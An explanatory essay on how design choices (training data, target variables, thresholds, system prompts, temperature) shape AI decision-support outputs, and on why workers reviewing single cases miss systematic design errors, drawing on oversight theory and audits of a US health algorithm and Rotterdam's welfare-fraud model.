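# Human Design Choices in AI Systems and the Limits of Worker Oversight

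## What people decide when they build an AI system, and what the worker sees

Many organisations now use AI systems that produce a score, ranking, draft or recommendation and leave the formal decision to a member of staff. These are usually called decision-support systems. Benefits offices use them to pick applications for investigation, hospitals to mark suspicious areas on scans, employers to rank candidates, and software companies to write code that a programmer approves. The organisation relies on its staff for human oversight, which means monitoring a system's operation and outputs and intervening when needed to prevent harm. But before staff see an output, other people have chosen the system's data, the quantity it predicts, the measure of success in training, and the settings that turn a calculation into words on a screen. These are design choices, and so is accepting a default that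 somebody else picked.

A caseworker in a city benefits office might open an application for income support and find it marked "investigate." (Amsterdam built a welfare system for a similar purpose.) If she follows the mark, the applicant will have to provide bank statements and wait some weeks for an answer. If she rejects it, which is an override, the application goes forward for payment. The file lists the applicant's household, income and housing costs but doesn't explain how the mark came about. To find out, she would have to trace a series of decisions that other people made before the applicant applied.

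### From old case files to a score

The first decision was to build the system at all. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate decision that comes before those about data, labels, model design, objectives, testing and deployment, and they allow that the best answer to a problem may involve no technology. They also observe that a small number of people usually make the later decisions centrally. Their paper proposes giving affected groups a say and contains no measurements, but its list of decisions helps trace where the caseworker's mark came from.

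Next came the training data, the examples a system learns from. Suppose the developers took 40,000 closed applications from the past five years. Somebody decided that five years was the right span, that withdrawn applications should stay out, and that postcode should stay in. Each example also needed a label, a recorded answer. In many projects hired annotators supply the labels, and as Bachmann and colleagues point out, annotators often disagree, so someone must choose how to combine their answers. In a benefits office the labels come from earlier caseworkers, who wrote "error found" or "no error found" at the end of an investigation without knowing they were labelling data. They investigated only some applications, so the developers had to decide whether to drop the uninvestigated ones or count them as free of error.

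After the label, designers choose the target variable, which is the recorded quantity the system predicts. The office cares about wrong payments, but its records hold something narrower, such as whether an investigation led to the recovery of an overpayment. That target does not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud, and it does not count cases where an applicant claimed too little. It also depends on where earlier investigators looked. If they concentrated on self-employed applicants, the records will contain more discovered errors for that group, regardless of its true error rate.

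Training also needs an objective, a measure to optimize. A common objective is to minimize the average prediction error across all examples. This average weights every application equally unless the designers decide otherwise, so it can be low even when predictions for a small group of applicants are poor. Bachmann and colleagues count objectives among the choices that build in trade-offs between goals such as accuracy, fairness and cost.

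Only now does any calculation start. In one of the simplest kinds of model, the probability p that an application contains an error is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ))

where the x's are facts from the application, such as income or household size, and the w's are weights. The weights are parameters: numbers inside the model that training sets from the data. No one at the office typed them in. A large language model has billions of them.

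Hyperparameters are settings that people choose, or accept by default, before training or use. The simple model above usually has at least one. To stop the model from fitting chance patterns in the old files, developers add a penalty to the objective, so that training minimises the average prediction error plus λ(w₁² + … + wₖ²). A person sets λ before training finds the weights w₁, …, wₖ. A large λ shrinks all the weights towards zero and makes applicants who really differ score more alike, while a very small one lets quirks of a few old cases affect the scores. Developers can have a program search for a good λ, but they still choose the range it searches and the test it uses to compare values.

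Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, lists a dozen kinds of design choice that a practitioner must make at a minimum, including the model family, the training schedule, the rule for when to stop and the method of evaluation. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project involves fifty or more choices, sometimes several hundred. This is one researcher's estimate, from an independent monograph, and it counts nearly everything a person specifies as a choice. Kriuk concedes that default values mostly work, but whoever set them had other data and purposes in mind.

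### The threshold

The model gives the caseworker's applicant a score, say 0.3. The system compares that score with a threshold to determine whether to output "investigate". People can't choose the threshold from data alone, because it also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

Let C_miss be the cost of missing an error and C_false the cost of a needless investigation, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the office leaves an application alone, it runs a chance p of missing an error, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. If it investigates, it runs a chance 1 − p of having troubled someone for no reason, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Investigating is the cheaper course when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

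p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed error and a needless investigation count equally, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed error counts four times as much, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The office would not investigate the applicant who scores 0.3 under the first value judgement but would under the second, even though the data, model and score are the same. The decision changes when a missed error counts a little over 2.3 times as much as a needless investigation (0.7 divided by 0.3).

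Most of the loss from a missed overpayment falls on the public budget, while much of the harm from a needless investigation falls on the applicant, as delay and worry. Someone has to decide how to weigh one against the other, and applicants seldom make that decision.

The formula applies only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about thirty in a hundred applications scored 0.3 really contain an error, and if the office can act on every flag. Many managers would instead set the threshold by capacity. If the investigators can handle fifty cases a week, the cut-off goes wherever it yields fifty flags. The formula then shows what trade-off that cut-off implies. If it lands at 0.6, the office is acting as though a needless investigation were one and a half times as bad as a missed error, even if no one there believes that and the office is simply short of investigators.

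People also set an earlier cut-off, the standard a finished system must meet before anyone uses it. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a job application filter that affected groups would accept only if it were shown to have sufficiently low bias. They suggest setting such standards at the start of a project and using the median of the figures people propose, so that extreme proposals carry little weight.

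### What reaches the screen

Finally, designers choose what the caseworker sees. They could show her the score, the threshold, the facts that raised the score, or a comparison with similar applications. In this office, they chose to show only one word. An application that scores 0.21 therefore looks the same to her as one that scores 0.95, though a small change in the threshold would remove the first from the pile and almost no change would remove the second.

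She also sees only a selection of the applications. If the office sends her only the marked ones, she never sees those that scored below the threshold, including any with errors the system missed. She can learn from experience how often marked applications turn out to have no error, but not how often the system misses one.

### The same decisions in a language model

When the caseworker writes a letter to the applicant, she may start from a draft by a language model, a system that generates text. The people who built the model made choices comparable to those behind the mark, and several of their choices are on public record.

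Developers begin with data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which the company published in September with its model Claude Fable 5.1, describes a proprietary mix of material from the public internet, datasets both public and private, and synthetic data that other models produced, all of it cleaned and filtered. The description names the kinds of source but does not itemise them or give their proportions. Anthropic's *Glossary* explains that initial training teaches a model to predict the next word in a text, and that the resulting model is not yet good at answering questions or following instructions.

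Developers then use human ratings to steer the model towards useful answers. People rank two or more example texts, and further training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the higher-ranked ones. Anthropic engages workers through data-work platforms for this "preference selection", as well as for safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Like the recovered overpayment in the benefits system, these rankings are a recorded stand-in for what the developer cares about. A rater who does not know a rule of the benefits scheme can give a high ranking to a letter that gets the rule wrong.

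Developers also write down how a model should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it directly in training, to create synthetic data and to rank responses. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that its equivalent, the Model Spec, contains a small set of hard rules that neither users nor businesses building on the model can override, and a larger set of defaults, on matters such as tone, that they can. In one of the Spec's examples, a user requests a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model is supposed to write it without first asking the user to justify the venture ethically. Another developer could have decided the reverse. OpenAI itself argues that a more intelligent model would not settle such questions, because intelligence does not determine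 which trade-offs between values to make.

Workers can compare an AI system's output with the developer's published rules. OpenAI argues that publishing the behaviour it aims for helps people tell faults from intended behaviour. Published rules are weaker evidence of what a given model will do, since OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its own. Training can lag behind revisions to the rules, can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts them, and cannot cover every situation the model will meet in use.

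The benefits office, or the firm that supplies its software, then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that apply throughout a conversation and take precedence over what the user types. If the supplier's prompt includes "keep letters under 150 words", the draft may leave out the paragraph on how to appeal, and the caseworker sees a short letter but not the instruction that shortened it. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, report that most providers keep these prompts confidential and tell their models not to reveal them. They warn that users may think a habit comes from the model itself when it comes from the prompt. They also document that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, added and deleted instructions about politically incorrect claims and independence of view within one week in July 2025. A supplier could change the office's letters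 overnight in the same way, without retraining the model.

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words when it generates text. Low values favor the most probable wording, and higher values produce more variety. Anthropic, like many programmers, calls temperature a "parameter", but it belongs with the hyperparameters because people set it rather than training. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that a chatbot gives different answers to the same question because developers deliberately built in randomness, which makes the variation a result of a human decision. That is largely right, though Anthropic notes that outputs can vary somewhat even at temperature zero.

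Who controls a setting can change from one model to the next. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* requires customers using that model, released in June 2026, to leave temperature unset or at 1.0, so an office could not adjust it to get steadier wording. Customers can vary effort, which governs how much work the model puts into a response. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists five effort levels for the newer model, with "high" as the default and "medium" as a way to save money. A manager who picks "medium" to cut the bill has made a design choice about the letters, and the caseworker has no reason to know of it.

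The same guide shows how a default setting can affect what a worker sees when supervising a longer task. Claude Fable 5.1 generates short progress notes between steps when it uses software tools, but by default these reach the customer's program with no readable text. A programmer following the work can read the notes only if whoever built the interface has switched them on.

Finally, many offices connect a model to their own files, so that a search retrieves relevant passages and supplies them along with the request. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. It can make answers more accurate and current, but Anthropic cautions that the improvement is limited by the quality of the collection and the search. If the collection still holds last year's income limits, the model's drafts will state those limits fluently in every letter that mentions them.

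### Forms of oversight and kinds of error

Organisations use "human oversight" to mean several different jobs. A worker may approve each output before it takes effect, as the caseworker does with her marks and letters. Someone may instead monitor a system that acts without waiting for approval, and interrupt it if necessary, as a programmer might while software agents change code. Or a manager or committee may periodically review error rates and complaints across thousands of cases and decide whether to adjust the system or withdraw it. Policy documents often call these "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human in command". An organisation can have workers approve each output without having anyone review the system's overall performance.

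Any of these jobs can become a formality. Oversight is meaningful when the person doing it has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. Some laws also use this standard to determine whether a decision counts as automated. One threat to meaningful oversight is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking or to miss what the system fails to flag. Another is that some errors aren't visible in the material the worker is given, however carefully they check it.

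A case error is an output that is wrong for one case. For example, if an employer files the same payslip twice, the applicant's income appears doubled and the score jumps. The caseworker can open the bank statement, see one payment, and override the mark. This takes a few minutes and fully repairs the damage.

A design error is a fault in the data, target, objective or settings that affects many cases in the same way. Suppose earlier investigators checked self-employed applicants far more often than others, and the model now scores all self-employed applicants too high. Each file looks reasonable on its own, since self-employed people do sometimes misreport their income. If the caseworker overrides one flag, the next self-employed applicant's score will still be too high. Comparing many applications, including those that nobody flagged, would show evidence of the fault, but she has no access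 to such a comparison.

She might notice a run of fruitless investigations, but this would be poor evidence of a design error. With the threshold at 0.2, most applications just above it should turn out to be clean even when the system is working as its designers intended. Ten clean files in a row at that score would occur by chance about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If she thinks that a missed overpayment should not count four times as much as a needless investigation, she is disputing a value judgement rather than identifying an error, and the bank statements she checks cannot settle that dispute.

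Seeing a design choice, judging it and changing it are separate abilities. Even if the office displayed the threshold on the caseworker's screen, she could not judge it without knowing what happened to the applications below it, or change it without authority that caseworkers rarely have. By contrast, she could quickly judge the system prompt's instruction to "keep letters under 150 words" if someone showed it to her. Which of the decisions behind an output can a worker see, judge or change, and who can act on the others?

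## Theories of what a human overseer must know and be able to do

### Where discretion goes

An official who decides a case by hand makes most of the judgements in it. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces what happened to those judgements at two Dutch agencies as computers took over the work. One agency paid student grants, and until the 1960s its officers decided who was gifted and poor enough for a grant and how large it should be. They knew many of the students and had wide latitude. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

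The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first only to store records and print decisions. But automating one step forced it to standardise the step before. Printed decisions required fixed categories of outcome, which required a standard method of assessment, which in turn required a fixed list of facts. By the early 1980s the officers were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. In 1986 a new law set out the assessment in detail, and data-entry clerks replaced the officers. After that, a person assessed an application only if the student objected to the result.

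Bovens and Zouridis call the first arrangement a street-level bureaucracy and the second a screen-level one. They saw the agency moving towards a system-level bureaucracy, in which no member of staff handles individual cases. Discretion then passes to system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who decide what a vague term means and which databases to connect. For example, the student finance system contained an algorithm for travel expenses based on a reading of the law that an administrative court rejected. The algorithm affected every student who came under it, whereas an officer's prejudice about sewing affected only the students that officer dealt with.

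Bovens and Zouridis do not want to bring back the old officers. They cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the system supported only part of the decision, because civil servants then relied too heavily on the system. Bovens and Zouridis suggest on that evidence that having people work at screens may be the worst of the three arrangements. That would be a problem for any organisation that relies on a person at a screen as its safeguard.

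Both agencies applied detailed if-then rules to huge numbers of cases, and the 2002 article leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) later applied the system-level label to organisations that use data science to direct their resources and interventions. These organisations may have no written rule for a court to examine. Training derives the rule from data that designers selected, as in the benefits office, so the designers have no less discretion, though it is harder to find.

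In *Bias in Computer Systems*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) define bias as systematic unfair treatment and divide it into three kinds by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society, institutions or the designers' own attitudes. Technical bias comes from technical limits and choices, such as a screen too small to show every option at once. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind. Designers can look for the first two kinds before they release a system, but the staff who use it may be the first to notice the changed circumstances that lead to emergent bias.

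### Conditions for control: a recruiter and a ranked shortlist

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring system in which all of these biases could occur. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. One module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. Suppose the software then ranks 300 applicants and shows a recruiter the top twenty.

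If earlier assessors favoured a certain way of speaking, the 1,000 examples may pass on that preexisting bias. The transcription errors are technical bias. If the firm starts to advertise abroad, more applicants will speak in ways the module handles badly, and a fault that once affected a few people will affect many, which is emergent bias. The recruiter may well know about the new advertisements before the software's supplier does.

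The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account of it that is meant to apply more widely. The paper argues that being "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control, because a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but lacks the information or the options to influence what happens. It proposes two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

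Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test is what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies but had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Applied to hiring, the condition requires that the software would not rank an unsuitable applicant highly, and that it would rank a suitable one highly across a wide range of microphones and accents. The software could put twenty excellent people at the top and still fail the second requirement, because a suitable applicant with a bad microphone is at rank 140, where the recruiter does not look.

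The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand two things. They are what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets the condition. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The same could happen at the hiring firm. The supplier's engineers may know that transcription gets worse with unfamiliar accents but regard hiring decisions as the customer's business, while the recruiter accepts responsibility for those decisions but believes the transcripts. A paragraph in the user manual explaining the problem with accents might be enough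 for the recruiter to meet the condition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that meeting the tracking and tracing conditions does not make a system good. An employer who wanted to exclude foreign speakers, and knew that the software did so, could satisfy both conditions. The theory also does not settle whose reasons the software should track when the recruiter, the firm and the law conflict.

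In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and hold that an individual overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it through, and a job too dull for anyone to stay attentive can destroy it. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. In their view, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible but also needs fitting intentions to be effective.

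A recruiter can meet these conditions for one fault and fail them for another in the same software:

| Condition | One applicant's garbled transcript | Lower scores for a whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | He can ignore the score and invite the applicant | He cannot change or stop the scoring module |
| Epistemic access | He can compare the transcript with the video, if a warning leads him to it | He has no error rates by group |
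| Self-control | He needs a few unhurried minutes | Close attention to each file still leaves the pattern hidden |
| Fitting intentions | He must care enough to do the extra work | He may resist inviting people who look weaker on paper |

The last entry reflects a role conflict that Sterz and colleagues describe. A human resources manager has to invite the best candidates and also guard against unfairness, and these duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite more people who appear less suitable. Requiring a recruiter to file a report when he overrides the software, but not when he follows it, may not help either, because he may let a doubtful ranking stand if he cannot put his doubts into words. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests treating intentions partly as a matter of job design, since people are more likely to want to do satisfying work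 properly.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" knowledge and power undefined, because overseeing an aircraft requires different amounts than overseeing a hiring shortlist. An employer therefore cannot tell from the definition how much training or time is enough. The definition is more useful for diagnosing failures of oversight, because it distinguishes a recruiter who did not know about a fault from one who knew but could do nothing about it.

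Gaube and colleagues divide oversight among several people. The recruiter works in the real-time layer, where people correct single outputs. A technician in the systemic layer follows scores over time and across groups of applicants, and a compliance officer decides whether a reported pattern is unfair. Both can stop the scoring module. Each of the three is supposed to report to the others. If the recruiter corrects ten bad rankings and tells nobody, the technician loses ten pieces of evidence. But when Gaube and colleagues documented the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

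Gaube and colleagues also distinguish how much an organisation asks of its overseers. The least demanding arrangement is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. If the transcription module reports that it could not process a recording, the recruiter watches the video and judges it himself. Error detection is more demanding, because he must find bad rankings without such a report. The most demanding goal is synergy, in which he corrects bad rankings and leaves good ones unchanged well enough that he and the software together choose better than either would alone. A firm that buys ranking software to improve its hiring usually hopes for synergy, but it may have equipped the recruiter only for handover.

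### How oversight becomes empty

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper on process plants and aircraft, explains why automation tends to undermine the people who supervise it. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but leave them whatever tasks the designers could not automate. Operators then lose the skills they no longer practise, even though they need more skill than usual when something goes wrong. People are also poorly suited to watching for rare faults, since even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Managers sometimes require a written log to keep operators alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

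Bainbridge's most serious irony is that an organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The person cannot follow the calculation at the computer's speed, so they can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. It is unclear how human judgement that was not good enough to make the decision could be good enough to accept or reject it. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

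The problem of taking over within seconds hardly arises in an office, where a recruiter can spend an hour on one file. The loss of skill does carry over. Bainbridge worried that the first monitors of automated plants relied on skills they had gained as manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. A recruiter who has read only shortlists made by software has little practice in finding a good candidate among unsorted applications, and he would need that skill to notice that the software had missed one.

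The way a system or workplace is set up can also make oversight ineffective. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include people merely to rubber-stamp the result. The Dutch grants officers fit this description decades before machine learning became a common concern. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that disregards what the overseer does. If hiring software sends its invitations at noon whether or not the recruiter has opened the list, the recruiter's "approve" button is a pseudo-option.

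Such a person may still take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it instead of the human. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. A hiring firm facing a discrimination complaint could similarly shift blame to its recruiter by pointing out that a trained professional approved every invitation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that holding people responsible who lack the relevant kind of control is unfair and may fail in court.

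*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured how participants saw their own part in the crash, which an employer or a court might judge differently.

### What a person with other information can add

Bainbridge's impossible task arises when the person and the computer judge the same facts, and often they do not. The second agency that Bovens and Zouridis studied collected speeding fines. Before a reform in 1990, a driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might persuade the public prosecutor to reduce the fine. No camera recorded the missing sign, so the prosecutor did not need to measure speed better than a camera to make this decision. After the reform, the law no longer allowed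 such reductions, and the new agency had no means of making them. Such facts are easily lost when an agency turns rules into software, and Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which let citizens raise circumstances that the algorithm does not take into account. Such a clause works only if someone on the staff has the authority to act on what the citizen says.

How strong such outside information must be depends on how accurate the software is. Suppose the hiring software labels each applicant suitable or unsuitable and is right 80% of the time. The odds that any one label is wrong are 1 to 4. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the recruiter should override the label only when his own evidence raises those odds above even. The evidence must therefore be more than four times as likely to turn up when the label is wrong as when it is right. It must also be something the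 software has not already taken into account. A transcript that turns "I led the audit" into "I left the audit" might meet that standard, but a vague dislike of someone's manner will not.

If the software improves until it is right 95% of the time, the odds of an error fall to 1 to 19. To justify an override, the recruiter's evidence must then be more than nineteen times as likely if the software is wrong as if it is right. Bainbridge's argument therefore still partly holds, because a reviewer has to know more as the system improves before an override does more good than harm, though someone with the right facts can still do the task.

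Sterz and colleagues reach a similar position. They agree with critics of oversight policies, such as the public policy researcher Ben Green, that there is little evidence that people reliably improve on automated decisions, but they also cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors. They describe one design that gives the person a narrower job. The software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. It proceeds on its own if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. This made the joint decisions more accurate on some tasks. The designers still choose the probability, which determines how many cases a person sees.

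### Why design errors escape case review

A caseworker can sometimes spot a design fault from a single file. If a letter states last year's income limit, a caseworker who knows the new limit can correct it without statistics. Other faults change how often the output is wrong, but each output still looks plausible. Gaube and colleagues note that some signs of trouble appear only in aggregate, and a sample-size calculation shows how many cases are needed to detect them.

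Suppose the hiring software wrongly flags 10% of suitable applicants as unsuitable when English is their first language, and 20% when it is not. An analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference where none exists. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 is the standard value for the 5% level (counting differences in either direction) and 0.84 is the value for 80% power. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.20, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 people in each group. All of them must be people whose true suitability is known.

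Suppose that in one year a recruiter learns that twenty applicants in each group were suitable. He should expect the software to have wrongly flagged about two of the English speakers and four of the others, a gap that chance could easily produce or hide. In about a quarter of such years, the group with twice the error rate would have no more wrong flags than the other. He would need ten years to collect enough cases to detect the difference, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the software. An analyst who could pool the records of ten such recruiters would have enough cases after one year.

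Pooled records can have the same gap as the benefits office's records. A firm usually doesn't interview applicants whom the software flags as unsuitable, so it never learns which of them could have done the job. To find out, it would have to assess a random sample of them regardless of their scores. That takes money and a decision by management, and a recruiter cannot make up for the missing assessments, however carefully he reads the files on his desk.

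The number of people needed to detect a fault depends heavily on its size. About 30 in each group would be enough to tell a 10% error rate from a 40% one, so a careful reviewer might notice a gross failure from his own cases. Telling 10% from 12% takes nearly 4,000 in each group, which may be more than a whole firm can gather. A reviewer does not need proof before he speaks up, however. If he has read three garbled transcripts from speakers with the same accent, he has good reason to ask the technician for the figures, but not yet to conclude that the software is unfair.

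Arguments of this kind can establish, without data, that a condition is necessary. A recruiter who sees only the top twenty applicants cannot find a suitable one at rank 140, and if he must follow the list, he cannot act on what he finds. Data are needed to learn how many reviewers work under such limits, and how often those with the right information and authority use both well. Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This exposed unclear responsibilities and missing support, but it did not measure how many errors overseers in these fields catch.

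## Audits of deployed systems: data, targets and thresholds traced to their effects

Calculations about an imagined recruiter can show which errors he would miss, but not whether real systems contain those errors. In a few cases, outsiders have obtained a working system's data, scores or code and traced one design choice to the people it affected. The best known of these audits examined the target that an American hospital algorithm was trained to predict. Two later audits examined models that selected welfare cases for investigation, focusing on the training data in Rotterdam and the definition of fairness in Amsterdam.

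### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, software of this type is applied to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest such products, using one academic hospital's records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They could see the software's inputs, target and scores as well as the patients' later health, a combination outsiders seldom get.

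The software used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital then automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who saw further information from the patients' records and considered whether to enrol them.

The score forecast spending with little racial bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust and discrimination in the clinic. Patients who needed treatment but didn't get it generated no bill for it, so the software gave them lower scores. A Black patient therefore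 had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8.

To see how this affected the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the proportion of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

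The second figure describes a selection with no health gap, which changing the target alone did not achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same data, changing only the target. The Black share of the highest-scoring patients was 14.1% for total cost, 21.0% for avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% for active chronic conditions. The chronic conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, with its top group accounting for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total cost model.

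The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the fault. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to replace the target with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors could enrol a referred patient whose record showed, for example, five chronic illnesses despite a middling score, but they corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. Random selection at each score level would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. The records therefore held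 enough information to correct much of the bias, though eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected who enrolled.

The doctor could not have learned from any single record that the scores ran low for Black patients in general. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, makes the same point about the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Clinicians saw the model's alerts one patient at a time. A later study of 38,455 hospitalisations found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

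Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to use a better target in a later version of the software. Other researchers have since used the case to study how designers could find such a fault earlier. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a target, because hospitals measure it well and it reliably reflects the use of care. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method that compares possible targets, and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased.

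*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when a model is trained on a flawed target, adding inputs can worsen its predictions of the real outcome. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed district. It takes fewer offences to build up that record there, so this person has probably offended less, yet is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the district to a model improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime. More generally, let Y be the outcome the designers care about, Y′ the recorded target, X the inputs already in the model, and Z a possible new input. If, among people with the same X, Z is positively correlated with Y′ but negatively correlated with Y, or the reverse, then leaving Z out reduces the average squared error in predicting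 Y, at least when the model is linear in Z. Designers can check the correlation with Y′ in their records, but they can rarely check the correlation with Y because they have not recorded Y.

### Rotterdam's past investigations

Rotterdam gave its welfare-fraud model 315 inputs. Between 2017 and 2021, the city used the model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by the risk that they had broken the rules, and in an average year it selected about the top 1,000 for investigation. An investigation could involve a request for bank statements or a home visit in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes. The consultancy Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the model and its code. The city refused to provide the training data but later accidentally released most of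 it in a file of charts.

The training records described 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. The city had selected some at random and others through anonymous tips or themed checks, such as one on all the men in a particular postcode. About half were labelled as having a violation, and the label did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud. In a random sample of recipients, only about 21% had a violation.

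Mixing these sources can create a pattern that does not exist in the population. Suppose one in five men and one in five women break a rule, but the men in the file came from random samples and the women from tips that proved right half the time. The records would show violations by 20% of the men and 50% of the women, and a model trained on them would rate women as higher risk. The city declined to explain in detail how it selected the people in the file, so outsiders cannot tell which groups the mixing affected.

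The file included only 52 people under 27, while a representative one would have included about 880. Yet age was the most important input, and being young raised a person's score. Even if the city had picked those 52 at random and found violations in half of them, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 36% to 64%. With 880 people, the range would have been about 47% to 53%.

Caseworkers supplied part of the data without knowing it. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a joint investigation by Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED, 54 of the inputs came from caseworkers' subjective assessments, such as whether a client's clothing and make-up suited a job application. The software stored a field for general comments as 1 if it contained any text and 0 if it was blank, so a note that a client "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect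 on the score as a note that the client did show such a desire. The manual that told caseworkers how to assess clients did not mention that their notes went into a fraud model.

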